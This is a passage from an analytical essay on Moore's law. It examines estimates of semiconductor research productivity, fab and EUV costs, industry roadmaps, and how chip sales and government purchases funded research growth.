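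The calculation holds the industry's research spending constant relative to wages, but still gives engineers better computers as chips improve, just as real engineers had. A β of 0.2 already includes the help from those computers, because Bloom and colleagues measured how research productivity changed without separating out the effect of better tools. The technological loop may therefore have contributed a good deal to Moore's law, but even with its help, a constant research effort could not have kept up the pace.

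The industry's progress did depend on rising research effort, but that effort produced unusually large gains. Between 1971 and 2014, the frozen industry would have used about a sixth as many researcher-years as the real one, and its chips would have ended up with about 1/3,300 as many transistors. If research effort rises by 7% a year, the number of transistors on a chip can grow by 35% a year. At the β values in the comparison above, the same 7% would sustain growth of about 2.3% a year in the productivity of the American economy and about 1% a year in corn yields.

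## Disputes over the research productivity measure

Critics have questioned how Bloom and colleagues measured progress and how they counted the research behind it. Their figures imply an r of 5, which is 35% yearly growth in transistors divided by 7% growth in research effort. Most of the objections amount to changing one of those two rates, which makes it possible to estimate how much each objection matters.

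### Percentages or transistors

Bloom and colleagues in effect treat an idea as a fixed percentage gain. An alternative is to count every added transistor equally. A 35% increase adds about 800 transistors to a chip with 2,300, but 2.8 billion to a chip with 8 billion. The yearly gain rose 3.4 million-fold between 1971 and 2014 while research effort rose 18-fold, so by this measure research productivity rose about 190,000-fold.

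Economists use percentages because they want to test Romer's theory, which is about percentage growth. Percentages also come closer to what a buyer gains. An extra 2,300 transistors would have doubled the number on a processor in 1971, but nobody would notice them on a processor today. Still, the blog Nintil points out that Bloom and colleagues could just as well have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve, and that they concede this. Nintil also cites the writer Scott Alexander, who thinks we should have expected steady progress from exponentially rising inputs.

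The two ways of counting are consistent. With β = 0.2 in the law of motion, the percentage gain per researcher falls as A<sup>−0.2</sup> while the number of transistors added per researcher rises as A<sup>0.8</sup>, and r is 5 whichever one we call research productivity.

### Cost per transistor

Using a different technology measure does change r. In *Measuring Moore's Law* (2020), the economist Kenneth Flamm looks at costs and prices. He explains that the cost of making a transistor is the cost of processing each unit area of good silicon multiplied by the transistor's area. Each new process node halved that area. The processing cost per unit area rose only slowly over the long run, because chipmakers occasionally reduced it by switching to larger wafers.

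New nodes arrived about every three years until the mid-1990s and then every two years until 2014. If processing costs had stayed constant, the cost of a transistor would have fallen by 21% a year in the first period and almost 30% in the second. With continuous compounding, transistors per dollar would have grown 23% and then 35% a year, or about 28% on average from 1971 to 2014. Dividing that average by 7% gives an r of 4.

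Figures that Intel showed its investors in 2015 imply slower progress. Between 2002 and 2014, the area per transistor fell by 96%, but the cost of processing each square millimetre rose 2.5-fold, so the cost per transistor fell by 89%. Transistors per dollar therefore grew by about 18% a year. If research effort was still growing by 7% a year, r was about 2.6. Flamm doubts these figures because they show the area per transistor shrinking by the same 38% at five nodes in a row. He suspects that Intel drew a trend line instead of averaging real chips.

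From about 2012, other companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom, complained that foundries' newest nodes brought little or no saving per transistor. Nvidia and AMD skipped the 20 nm node for their graphics chips and waited five years to move on from 28 nm. Samsung's director of foundry marketing said that the cost per transistor had gone up at 14 nm and would keep rising. Some of the published charts probably exaggerate the problem, because they seem to include the fixed cost of designing a chip and making its masks. But the industry had also lost its usual way of holding down processing costs, which was to move to larger wafers. It had expected to adopt 450 mm wafers at the 22 nm node but never did.

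Density growth slowed too. Intel began using its 14 nm node in 2014 and, when Flamm was writing, did not expect to sell 10 nm processors before late 2019. If a node still doubles density, one node in five years means growth of 14% a year. With research effort growing at 7%, that would give an r of 2. One late node is too little evidence to estimate r, but it suggests that the value of 5 fits the decades up to 2014 better than the years since.

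### Computation per dollar

Economists disagree sharply about how quickly chips have improved for their price, which is what buyers care about. The official American price index for microprocessors fell by nearly 50% a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s, but by only 3% a year from late 2011 to early 2015. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2015), in *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, estimated that prices adjusted for quality fell by 43% a year between 2008 and 2013, while the official index fell by 8% a year.

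Byrne and colleagues fault the official method, which follows the price of the same chip from one period to the next. This works if old chips get cheaper when better ones come out. But in the 2000s, they explained in a 2017 version of the paper, Intel began to leave a chip's posted price nearly unchanged for as long as the chip was on sale. If a company sells a better chip at the price of the old one and never marks the old one down, buyers get more for their money but the index does not move. Byrne and colleagues therefore used a hedonic index, which estimates statistically how price depends on a chip's characteristics.

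Flamm also built a hedonic index with a longer list of characteristics and found a marked slowdown. He argues that the contrary finding for Intel's processors most likely comes from variables missing from the statistical model. In his view, a speed-test score is not enough because features such as the number of cores also affect what a chip costs to make.

Two other kinds of evidence support Flamm. The first is the price of memory chips, a separate market that Intel's pricing does not affect. The export price of Korean DRAM chips fell by 38% a year from 2005 to 2011, then rose by 2% a year until 2016. The second is the speed of Intel's desktop processors on standard tests of everyday computing, which grew by 58% a year in the late 1990s but by 17% a year from 2005 to 2016. The slowdown therefore looks real, even if the official index overstates it.

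The value of r depends heavily on the choice of price index. A 43% yearly fall in price means that performance per dollar grows by 56% a year with continuous compounding, while an 8% fall means growth of about 8%. Dividing these rates by the 7% growth in research effort gives an r of 8 in the first case and 1.2 in the second, for the same chips in the same five years. Neither figure is a good guide to the technology, because five years is a short time and prices include a profit margin that can change for reasons unrelated to research.

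### Research missing from the count

Bloom and colleagues included foreign companies and 11 equipment makers, but company accounts leave out research at universities and government laboratories, and the work of suppliers outside the sample. The accounts also reflect the growing amount of computing each engineer used only where it appears as spending.

Uncounted research changes r only if it grew at a different rate from the counted research. If universities and governments did as much chip research as the companies in 1971, and their effort never grew, total effort rose 9.5-fold instead of 18-fold, or 5.2% a year, and r is 6.7. If instead nothing was missing in 1971 but half of all research was missing in 2014, effort rose 36-fold, or 8.3% a year, and r is 4.2. Even errors this large change r by less than 2, because they are spread over 43 years of growth.

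The opposite complaint is that the count includes too much, since many of the companies never made the densest chips. Nintil redid the calculation with only TSMC and the equipment suppliers, which work on manufacturing rather than chip design. Their research spending, divided by wages, rose 8.1-fold between 1995 and 2015. This matches the 8-fold rise in Bloom and colleagues' narrow series, so Nintil concludes that the original finding stands.

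The finding stands, but the two figures don't match. The narrow series took 43 years to rise 8-fold, which is growth of 4.8% a year and gives an r of about 7.3. Nintil's series took 20 years, which is 10.5% a year and gives an r of about 3.3. Part of the difference may come from TSMC, which was only eight years old in 1995, because any young company's research grows fast.

Nintil also asks whether some companies got worse at research. Intel's research spending rose 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015, while AMD's rose only 2.4-fold. Yet between 2016 and 2020 AMD's desktop processors became about six times faster on one popular test, while Intel's became only 1.5 times faster. This comparison makes AMD look better at research than it was, because AMD started far behind, could learn from Intel's work and left manufacturing to TSMC. Catching up costs less than leading, so AMD's record is weak evidence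 of what progress costs the industry as a whole.

### Less able researchers

When a field grows quickly, its recruits may be less able than the people already in it. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. The number of researchers rose about sixfold over those years, so by this estimate their combined ability only tripled.

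Ekerdt and Wu show why dividing spending by wages does not solve this problem, although it was meant to. If a laboratory doubles its staff with recruits who are half as able as the existing researchers and earn half as much, the wage bill and the combined ability of the staff both rise by 50%. The average wage falls by a quarter, so dividing the new wage bill by the new average wage, each relative to its old level, gives 1.5/0.75, or 2. By this measure research effort has doubled, as if every recruit were as able as the existing researchers.

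Nobody can observe ability directly, so Ekerdt and Wu infer it from pay. In surveys that followed the same people over time, researchers who left for other work had been earning about 8% less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin between research and other work are less able than the average researcher. The larger effect comes from education. College graduates rose from about 10% to 37% of the labour force, and the spread of their earnings widened, as it would if colleges had begun to admit people of more varied ability.

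The size of the estimate depends on the assumption that this selection explains all of the wider spread. If employers also began to pay more for the same top skills, ability fell by less than estimated. Other evidence also suggests that ability fell. In a 2026 appendix, Ekerdt and Wu report that scientists and engineers in a younger generation scored lower on tests than those in an older one, while other workers did not. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s also got about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after allowing for the year of the patent. Lower ability is one possible explanation, but newer inventors may also have less experience or more existing knowledge to master.

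The correction is large for the American economy. If productivity grows by 1.5% a year, the correction lowers β from 1.72 to 0.93, which raises r from 0.58 to 1.08, just above the threshold of 1. It matters less for chips. A 49% fall over 57 years is about 1.2% a year. If chip researchers followed the same path, their effective number grew by about 5.8% a year instead of 7%, which raises r from 5 to 6. But chip companies might have kept attracting the best graduates, or they might have had to lower their standards faster than other employers because they were hiring faster.

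Ekerdt and Wu call this effect transitional, because average ability stops falling once researchers make up a constant share of the workforce. An industry with a stable share could therefore get more from each increase in research effort than the historical record implies.

### More products to improve

Some growth economists think research seems less productive because it is spread over more products. In their view, a growing population develops more kinds of goods, the number of researchers per good stays the same, and each good improves at a constant rate. Bloom and colleagues tried to rule this out by studying single products such as chips and corn, where research productivity fell too.

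In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Trammell describes a 2025 reply by the economist Philippe Aghion and co-authors. Each product may well get harder to improve, but entrepreneurs can replace it with a new one that has more room for improvement. Research productivity could then fall for decades in every product that economists follow, while the whole economy kept growing without more research per product.

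The economist Trammell still thinks that ideas getting harder to find explains most of the decline in research productivity, and has found that nearly all of the rival models imply that an economy could in theory produce unlimited output in almost no time by cutting its range of products quickly enough. In these models, a constant number of researchers per product is enough for exponential growth, and with fewer products, each would get more researchers and improve faster. It is hard to believe that every country and company has overlooked such an opportunity. One early model avoids the problem by assuming that extra researchers on the same product soon add very little.

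The reply from Aghion and co-authors limits what we can infer from chips about the whole economy, but it does not change the estimate for chips. The industry followed a single line of improvement throughout, increasing the number of transistors on a chip. Variety matters only to the extent that companies spent their money on other things, such as software or chips for televisions. The narrow series, with its r of 7.3, is an attempt to exclude that spending.

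### Ideas or growth

Research can also produce disappointing results because good ideas no longer lead to growth. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) followed the patents of all American companies over 45 years. Patents per unit of research input rose. Companies whose patenting grew faster also raised their output per worker faster, and this relationship stayed fairly steady. The decline was in the part of companies' growth unrelated to patents.

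The steady link between patents and growth is evidence against the worry that companies now patent smaller ideas, and the 2025 version of the paper found little evidence of a general decline in high-quality patenting. If Fort and colleagues are right, something other than a shortage of ideas is holding back the economy. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* argues that if research is not the main constraint, a vast number of automated researchers would do less for growth than many people expect.

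This objection is serious for estimates that use sales or productivity, but it hardly affects the estimate for chips, because a transistor count measures the technology directly and doesn't depend on sales. Chip engineers may well have produced more patents each than their predecessors, but each doubling of the count still took far more research effort.

The table shows how each objection affects the headline r of 5. The corrections overlap, so they cannot be added together. None of them comes close to making research productivity constant.

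| Objection | Effect on r for chips | Approximate value of r |
|---|---|---|
| Each transistor should count equally | None | 5 |
| Cost per transistor is a better measure | Lower | 4 for 1971–2014; 2.6 with Intel's costs for 2002–2014 |
| Computation per dollar is a better measure | Unclear | 1.2 or 8 for 2008–2013, depending on the price index |
| The count leaves out some research | Either way | 4.2 to 6.7 in the examples above |
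| The count includes irrelevant research | Usually higher | 7.3 in the narrow series; 3.3 for TSMC and equipment suppliers since 1995 |
| Researchers became less able | Higher | 6, if chips followed the national trend |
| Research spread over more products | Higher, if at all | Up to 7.3, from the same narrow series |
| Growth, not ideas, became scarcer | Almost none | 5 |

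## What factories and lithography machines cost, and how the industry coordinated

Besides paying for research, chipmakers had to build or refit a factory for each new process node. Quartz (2026) puts the cost of a factory at about $4 million in the early 1970s and $10 billion to $20 billion or more today, with machines making up 70 to 80% of it.

### Rock's law

Moore credited a second law to Arthur Rock, an Intel board member. Rock's law holds that the cost of building a chip factory doubles every four years (Conversable Economist, 2025).

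The table compares reported prices with a price that starts at $4 million in 1970 and doubles every four years. The figures for 1980 and the early 1990s come from *The Fab visualizations*, which is unsigned. Those for 2003 and 2005 come from trade-press reports in Kiel University's *Costs of Chip Production*, the 2010 figure comes from MIT Technology Review (2010), and the rest come from Quartz.

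| Date | Reported price of a leading fab | Price if it doubled every four years |
|---|---|---|
| About 1970 | $4 million | $4 million |
| 1980 | $200 million | $23 million |
| Early 1990s | $1 billion | $180 million |
| 2003 | up to $4 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 2005 | $3 billion (Intel's Fab 32) | $1.7 billion |
| 2010 | $3–5 billion | $4.1 billion |
| 2015 | $14 billion | $9.7 billion |
| 2026 | $10–20 billion or more | $66 billion |

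On these figures, prices rose faster than Rock's law at first and more slowly later. The 1980 figure looks too high, since it implies that prices doubled in less than two years throughout the 1970s. From the early 1990s to 2015 they doubled only about every six years, and a typical new fab today costs far less than the law implies. Inflation also accounts for part of the rise. According to SemiWiki, the original $4 million is worth about $31 million in 2024 dollars, which raises the average doubling time since 1970 to about six years.

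Rock's own example does not fit the law either. *The price of independence*, an article from the IET, a British engineering institution, puts the cost at $12,000 in the late 1960s and $12 million in the late 1990s. That is a doubling every three years, and both sums are much too small for a whole fab.

A fab's price also depends on its size, and much of the increase paid for more output. Flamm cites an estimate that the cost of processing a square centimetre of silicon rose by 5.5% a year between 1983 and 1998, whereas Rock's law, under which the price of a fab doubles every four years, implies a rise of 19% a year. Rock's law is therefore a better guide to how much money a company needed to stay in the business than to the cost of making a chip.

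That sum is still growing, mainly because TSMC, the largest chipmaker, is building so many fabs at once. It expected to spend $40 billion to $42 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, according to Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Intel planned to spend about $18 billion that year. In July 2026 TSMC raised its budget for the year from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, with 70 to 80% of it for leading-edge processes, according to van Gerven's (2026) *TSMC raises 2026 capex to as much as $64B*. By October it had nearly 25 building projects under way, according to 张's (2026) report on its quarterly investor call, *台积电法说会*.

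### Why most companies dropped out

A fab costs almost as much to own when it is idle as when it runs. Suppose a company spends $15 billion on a fab that can process 50,000 wafers a month, and spreads the cost over five years. That comes to $5,000 per wafer if the fab is full, and $10,000 if it is half full. "The most expensive thing on the planet is a half-empty fab", an Intel manager told MIT Technology Review in 2010. A company with modest sales could not fill a leading fab, so each rise in the price of a fab forced more companies to stop building them.

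In the early 2000s, when the 130 nm node was new, more than 20 companies used it to make logic chips, the kind that compute. By 2016 only Intel, Samsung, TSMC and GlobalFoundries made them in large numbers at 14 or 16 nm. GlobalFoundries gave up on its 7 nm node in 2018. In the early 2020s, the Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* counted only TSMC, Samsung and Intel as able to make logic chips below 10 nm on a commercial scale. The number of companies making memory chips also fell. Flamm reports that Samsung, Hynix and Micron now make the vast majority of DRAM chips, and that every Japanese producer has left the market.

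Many of the companies that stopped manufacturing chips kept designing them. A foundry such as TSMC fills its fabs with orders from many customers and spreads its research costs across them, which gave companies like Nvidia access to manufacturing they could not have paid for alone.

Design has high fixed costs too. McKinsey's *Semiconductor design and manufacturing* estimates that designing a chip costs $175 million at 10 nm, $300 million at 7 nm and $540 million at 5 nm. The 5 nm design cost comes to $5.40 per chip if the company sells 100 million chips, but $540 if it sells one million. A company can therefore justify using the newest node only for products with very large sales or very high prices.

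The exits may have made research more efficient. When 20 companies develop the same node separately, they solve many of the same problems 20 times. Three companies duplicate less work, but they also have less competition to push them forward.

### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

The longest and best-known equipment project in the industry was extreme ultraviolet lithography, or EUV. EUV machines print with 13.5 nm light, which can draw much finer patterns than the 193 nm light used by the machines before them. Hiroo Kinoshita and colleagues at NTT, the Japanese telephone company, projected the first images with light of this kind in the mid-1980s. In 1997 Intel, AMD and Motorola formed the consortium EUV LLC, which put about $250 million into research at three American national laboratories. ASML joined in 1999. The consortium finished a prototype in 2001, and its members hoped to have EUV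 in their fabs by the middle of the decade.

They were more than ten years too optimistic, largely because the light was too dim. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine must work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors, each of which loses about 30% of it. After ten reflections, less than 3% is left. With a weak source, a machine prints too few wafers an hour to pay for itself. In the meantime, chipmakers kept using the older machines and printed the finest layers in several passes.

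In 2012 ASML turned to its three largest customers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, which agreed to contribute €1.38 billion over five years to its research on both EUV and machines for 450 mm wafers. They also bought 23% of ASML's shares for about €3.85 billion, but ASML passed that money on to its other shareholders, so only the €1.38 billion paid for research. Samsung began the first commercial production with EUV in 2018 and TSMC followed in 2019, more than thirty years after the first EUV images.

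ASML says it spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years. That figure excludes spending by its suppliers, the national laboratories and the chipmakers, but it is small compared with the industry's total research spending. American chip companies spent $50 billion on research and development in 2021 alone, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Advancing Semiconductor Research Report* (2022).

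The long delay between research and production makes little difference to estimates of r that compare each year's progress with the same year's research effort, as long as the delay is constant. Effort that is growing by 7% a year now was also growing by 7% a year a decade or two earlier, provided the trend goes back that far.

A single EUV machine costs about $200 million, according to the IET article. ASML's newer version, called High-NA, collects light over a wider range of angles to print finer patterns, and costs around €350 million. 张 reports that TSMC does not plan to adopt it until 2030, when it expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough for mass production. *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Shilov, 2026) describes chipmakers eager to place orders with ASML as far ahead as 2030, with demand likely to exceed supply in 2027 and 2028.

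### Which spending counts as research

A fab uses a finished manufacturing process to make chips. If a company builds a second identical fab, it doubles its output but learns little, so the money spent on that fab is not a research input. Money spent on a pilot line, where engineers try out a new process, is a research input, even though it also pays for buildings and machines. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, because engineers also learn something from ordinary production and yields rise with experience.

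Most of the money goes into production. Conversable Economist reports that TSMC typically spends 30 to 50% of its revenue on buildings and equipment, and often more than 40 to 60% when research is included. The difference between these ranges suggests that TSMC spends roughly three to five times as much on buildings and equipment as on research.

Counting the full price of fabs as research would distort r, the returns to research. A fab price that doubles every four years grows by about 17% a year with continuous compounding. If wages rose by 5% a year, the price of a fab measured in researchers' salaries grew by 12% a year. Dividing the 35% growth in transistors by 12% gives an r of about 3 instead of 5, but the lower figure would mostly reflect the growing size of fabs.

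Counting fab spending as research would also count some research twice. The price of a lithography machine has to cover what ASML spent on developing it, so chipmakers pay for ASML's research when they buy its machines. Bloom and colleagues already include the equipment makers' research directly. They were right to leave fab spending out of their measure of research effort, although Moore's law could not have continued without that spending.

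### How the industry set its dates

A new node needs many new technologies at once, so money alone was not enough. A lithography machine that prints finer lines is useless without masks, light-sensitive coatings and etching machines to match. Each comes from a different company, and none wants to finish years before the others. In the 1960s a large chipmaker did most of this work itself. By 2000, according to slides in a 2004 report from JEITA, the Japanese electronics industry association, only the very largest companies still tried to coordinate the next generation internally, at high cost and with much of the benefit going to others.

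American chipmakers first tried to coordinate formally because they feared Japanese competition. The Japanese government and chipmakers had jointly funded research in the late 1970s, and by the 1980s American companies were behind in manufacturing. In 1987, 14 of them formed a research consortium called SEMATECH. The Defense Department paid half of its $200 million annual budget. *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (Flamm, 2004) describes how the consortium's aims shifted in its early years, until a 1992 plan put much more weight on shortening the time between nodes.

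The industry's first national roadmap appeared in the same year. *Introduction to Technology Roadmapping* (Garcia, 1997) explains that such a roadmap sets common performance targets, lists alternative technologies with milestones for each, and lays out a shared path for research. Chipmakers and suppliers agreed on when each piece had to be ready. They also identified "showstoppers", the missing pieces that could hold up a whole node, and put more research into them. Raj Gupta, who ran the materials company Rohm and Haas, told The Technium that the roadmap specified how new materials had to perform and by when.

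The early roadmaps kept the traditional three years between nodes, but the 250 nm node arrived a year ahead of the 1994 schedule. The 1997 roadmap planned for the next node two years later. Government funding had ended in 1996. Because the supply chain was already international, the national roadmap became international after 1997, backed by industry associations from Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States.

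This arrangement lost its purpose as companies left the leading edge. Flamm writes that Intel and others reportedly withdrew around 2012. The roadmap's last edition came out in 2016. IEEE, the engineers' association, started a successor with a broader scope, but the few remaining leading chipmakers could plan directly with ASML and other suppliers.

Intel's two-year cycle stopped with its 14 nm node in 2014, before the common roadmap ended, so the end of the roadmap did not cause Intel's slowdown. TSMC continued without the roadmap, beginning volume production at 7 nm in 2018, 5 nm in 2020, 3 nm in 2022 and 2 nm in 2025. It plans its next full node, A14, for 2028. These dates show that TSMC kept up a schedule without a common roadmap, but they don't show how much each step achieved, because node names are only labels.

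### Did Moore's law fulfil itself?

Moore came to call his law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". In a 1996 remark quoted in The Technium, he reasoned that everyone in the industry knew they would fall behind if they did not stay on the curve. Flamm gave a similar account in 2004, in which companies planned around the expected schedule because they believed their competitors would keep to it, even though they might have earned more if everyone had moved more slowly. Such expectations can reinforce themselves without the technological loop in which better chips help engineers design the next ones.

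The faster pace of the 1990s is the best evidence for this view. SEMATECH set out to shorten the cycle, the roadmap gave suppliers a reason to believe it would happen, and the time between nodes fell from three years to two. But Flamm points out that Korean and Taiwanese competitors were also putting pressure on American companies. Intel had its own reason to hurry, because in 1991 it was three years behind the leading memory makers. It caught up only in 1997, by introducing nodes every two years while others took three. Flamm doubts that anyone can separate the effects of coordination from those of announcing a faster schedule.

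The dates that the industry did not keep are better evidence of whether the roadmaps were self-fulfilling. If they were, a slower schedule should have slowed the industry down. The 1999 roadmap planned a return to a longer cycle, but chipmakers introduced the 130 nm node in 2001, just two years after the previous one. The 2000 roadmap scheduled the return to a three-year cycle for after 2005, but Intel kept to roughly two years until 2014. Companies seem to have tried to beat the schedule.

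The industry also missed deadlines it badly wanted to meet. The planned move to 450 mm wafers never happened, EUV arrived more than a decade late, and Intel's 10 nm node slipped by years even though the company had built its marketing around a two-year cycle. Shared expectations could lead companies to invest at the same time and discourage them from falling behind, but they could not solve technical problems such as EUV's dim light source.

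A shared schedule also does not reduce the research effort needed. In the law of motion with λ = 1 and β = 0.2, moving from a doubling every three years to one every two raises the growth rate from 23% to 35% a year. This requires 50% more research effort immediately. To maintain the new pace, effort must then grow by 7% a year instead of 4.6%.

Coordination could reduce research spending if companies stopped duplicating each other's work. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, compared the accounts of SEMATECH's members with those of other American chip companies. They estimated that membership led companies to cut their combined research spending by about $300 million a year, which they attributed to sharing. The National Research Council's *Securing the Future* (2003) contains a critique of their data and method, and describes the effect as small and only marginally significant.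 Even a 10% saving across the whole industry, spread over the 43 years from 1971 to 2014, would lower the estimated growth of research effort by only about a quarter of a percentage point a year.

Expectations help explain why Moore's law kept such a steady pace without the exact balance that a technological loop would need. Companies that aim for a fixed pace hire more researchers when they fall behind and have less reason to when they are ahead. The pace stays steady for as long as they can afford the growing number of researchers it requires.

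## Chip sales as the source of research money

Chipmakers could keep adding researchers mainly because customers kept spending more on chips. Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. If chip sales had grown only as fast as wages, the industry would have had to spend an ever larger share of its revenue on research. For example, a share of about 1% in 1971 would have grown to about 20% by 2014.

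In the economic loop, better chips can fund further research by increasing sales. When engineers fit more transistors on a piece of silicon, each transistor costs less and computation gets cheaper. Uses that were too expensive become worthwhile, and existing customers buy more. If total sales rise, chipmakers can hire more engineers for the next generation, and their work makes computation cheaper again.

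Siebert and Zulehner's *The Impact of Market Demand and Innovation* models part of this loop in the memory chip market. In the model, a company must earn back what it spent on developing each generation to survive. The paper uses this condition to infer the cost of developing a generation from companies' decisions to enter the market, leave it or produce more.

The loop also needs buyers with a use for the extra computation. Tillman (2019) makes this point in *The Mechanics of Moore's Law* but also treats long exponential growth as a distinctive sign of positive feedback. That inference is too strong, because buyers whose demand does not depend on falling prices can also fund steadily growing research.

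### Sales and research budgets

The table shows the growth in chip sales, in each year's prices. The figures up to 1985 cover only part of the world market and come from *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a RAND paper on the American government's role in the industry. Those for 2001 and 2024 come from the Semiconductor Industry Association's *2025 Factbook* (2025). The last three rows are from World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), the industry's statistics body, as given in its *Global Semiconductor Market grows 26% in 2025 to $796 billion* (2026) and IT之家's *WSTS预测：2026年全球半导体市场规模达1.8万亿美元，2027年冲击2.6万亿美元* (2026).

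| Year | Sales | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | $0.5 billion | American shipments |
| 1970 | $1.3 billion | American shipments |
| 1977 | $4.6 billion | American shipments |
| 1985 | $13 billion | The ten largest companies selling on the open market |
| 2001 | $139 billion | World |
| 2024 | $631 billion | World |
| 2025 | $796 billion | World |
| 2026 | $1,803 billion (forecast) | World |
| 2027 | $2,599 billion (forecast) | World |

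American semiconductor shipments grew by about 22% a year between 1955 and 1977, with continuous compounding. World sales grew by only 6.6% a year between 2001 and 2024, and even that rate is inflated by the low starting point, because sales had just crashed in 2001.

American chip companies spent $70 billion on research and development in 2024, or 22% of their sales. The Semiconductor Industry Association reports that this spending had grown by about 7.5% a year since 2001, which implies that the companies spent about 19% of their sales on research in 2001. Sales growth therefore accounts for roughly nine-tenths of the growth in research spending, and the increase in the share of sales spent on research accounts for the rest. Chip companies elsewhere spend a smaller share. A comparison based on slightly different data gives 17.7% for the United States, about 12% for Korea and Taiwan, 9%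 for China and 6% for Japan.

Over two decades, American chip companies spent a roughly fixed share of their sales on research, though the share varied from year to year. It rose in 2001 and 2002, when sales fell sharply and companies cut research much less. It fell in 2003–04 and 2020–21 because sales grew faster than companies had expected.

### How buyers respond to lower prices

Lower chip prices can reduce revenue. If the price halves and buyers take 50% more chips, revenue falls by a quarter. Economists measure buyers' response to price by the price elasticity of demand, ε, the percentage rise in the quantity sold when the price falls by 1%. A lower price raises revenue only if ε is above 1.

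Memory chips in the 1970s give a rough idea of how much sales grew as prices fell. Slomovic reproduces a chart for 1973 to 1978 in which the price per bit fell to 68% of its earlier level each time cumulative output doubled. If yearly output grew at the same rate as cumulative output, the quantity sold rose about 1.8% for each 1% fall in price (ln 2 / ln(1/0.68) ≈ 1.8).

That ratio probably overstates ε, because higher output also lowers prices. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, studied seven generations of memory chips between 1974 and 1992 and found that costs fell by an average of about 20% each time cumulative output doubled. If a growing economy doubles the demand for memory, manufacturers gain experience and the price drops, so the price falls as quantity rises even if no buyer responds to the price.

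The elasticity may also change as a product matures. Kim and Lee (2009), in *Measuring the role of technology-push and demand-pull*, conclude from the memory market that manufacturers' ability to innovate drives progress early on, and that demand matters more later, as buyers become more sensitive to price. Their theory produces this pattern partly by assuming that price sensitivity rises over time, so it is weak evidence about the cause. Still, using a single value of ε for half a century is clearly a simplification.

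### When the loop pays for itself

As an illustration, suppose that research is a fixed share of sales, and that sales grow only because prices fall. Suppose also that the price of a transistor falls at 35% a year, as fast as the number on a chip rises. The quantity sold then grows at ε times 35%, while the price falls at 35%, so sales and research both grow at

n = (ε − 1) × 35%

For research effort to grow at the observed 7% a year, the price elasticity of demand (ε) has to be 1.2. When the price of a transistor falls by about 30% in a year, buyers take 52% more transistors, and sales rise by about 7%. With returns to research (r) of 5, a 7% yearly rise in research effort produces 35% yearly growth in transistors per chip (continuously compounded), which lowers the price by about 30% again, so the loop sustains steady exponential growth by itself.

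This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because r and the required ε are both calculated from the same two growth rates. Dividing 35 by 7 gives r = 5, and dividing 7 by 35 gives ε − 1 = 0.2, so their product is 1. Any other pair of growth rates would give the same product, and so a loop that was just strong enough. The calculation shows how strongly buyers would have had to respond to lower prices for the loop to work alone, but it can't show that they responded that strongly.

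The result also depends on measuring prices and sales relative to wages, as research effort is. If wages rise by 4% a year, sales in dollars must grow by 11% a year to pay for 7% more researchers. The result depends too on taking λ to be 1 and ignoring the years between research and sales.

Demand can grow for outside reasons as well, such as a larger population or a government programme. Call this outside growth d, the rate at which sales would rise relative to wages if chip prices stood still. Research effort then grows at (ε − 1)g + d, where g is the growth rate of the technology, and steady growth settles at

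g = r × d / (1 − r(ε − 1))

With r = 5, ε = 1.1 and outside growth of 3.5% a year, transistors grow by 35% a year. Without the loop (ε = 1), they would grow by 17.5% a year, so the loop doubles the growth rate even though it is too weak to sustain growth alone.

The table shows how much outside demand would have to grow, at different elasticities, for research effort to grow by 7%, and what would happen if that demand then stopped growing.

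| ε | Research growth from cheaper chips | Outside growth needed | Growth rate of transistors once outside demand is constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −3.5% a year | 10.5% a year | Halves in 10 years |
| 1.0 | None | 7% a year | Halves in 14 years |
| 1.1 | 3.5% a year | 3.5% a year | Halves in 29 years |
| 1.2 | 7% a year | None | Stays at 35% |
| 1.3 | 10.5% a year | −3.5% a year | Doubles in 14 years |

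Small differences in ε have large effects. With an ε of 1.8, the ratio for memory chips in the 1970s, the loop would make the equation reach infinity in under five years. Nothing like that happened, which is another reason to think much of the growth in memory sales came from outside the loop.

### The government as early buyer

The first market for integrated circuits developed while they still cost many times as much as the parts they replaced. Early chips were also slow, and each replaced only a handful of components. According to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, military and aerospace customers accepted the price because chips were small and used little power. A demonstration computer built for the Air Force in 1961 used 587 chips in place of 8,500 transistors and other components.

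In 1962 NASA announced that the prototype guidance computer for its Apollo spacecraft would use integrated circuits, and the Air Force soon chose them for its Minuteman II missile. IBM, then the largest private customer for semiconductors, decided against them for its new computers. The American government bought every integrated circuit sold in 1962, for a total of $4 million.

Slomovic explains that large military orders gave manufacturers practice, which lowered costs, and that advance payments reduced their risk. The military also wanted more than one supplier for each part, so companies had to share know-how. Robert Noyce, who co-invented the integrated circuit and ran Fairchild's semiconductor division, estimated that $2 million of government money led to about $100 million of research and development. In *Integrated circuits in military equipment*, he credited the military with giving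 suppliers the market and the motivation to complete the work.

Prices then fell far enough to attract other customers. Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965) reports that many components had at first cost more than $100, but that manufacturers of industrial equipment could now buy simple circuits for a dollar. Government purchases of integrated circuits rose from $35 million in 1964 to $115 million in 1968, while other customers' purchases rose from about $6 million to $197 million, so the government's share fell from 85% to 37%. Electronics World puts the military share for 1964 lower, at about 65%, which would make private growth slower but still much faster than the government's.

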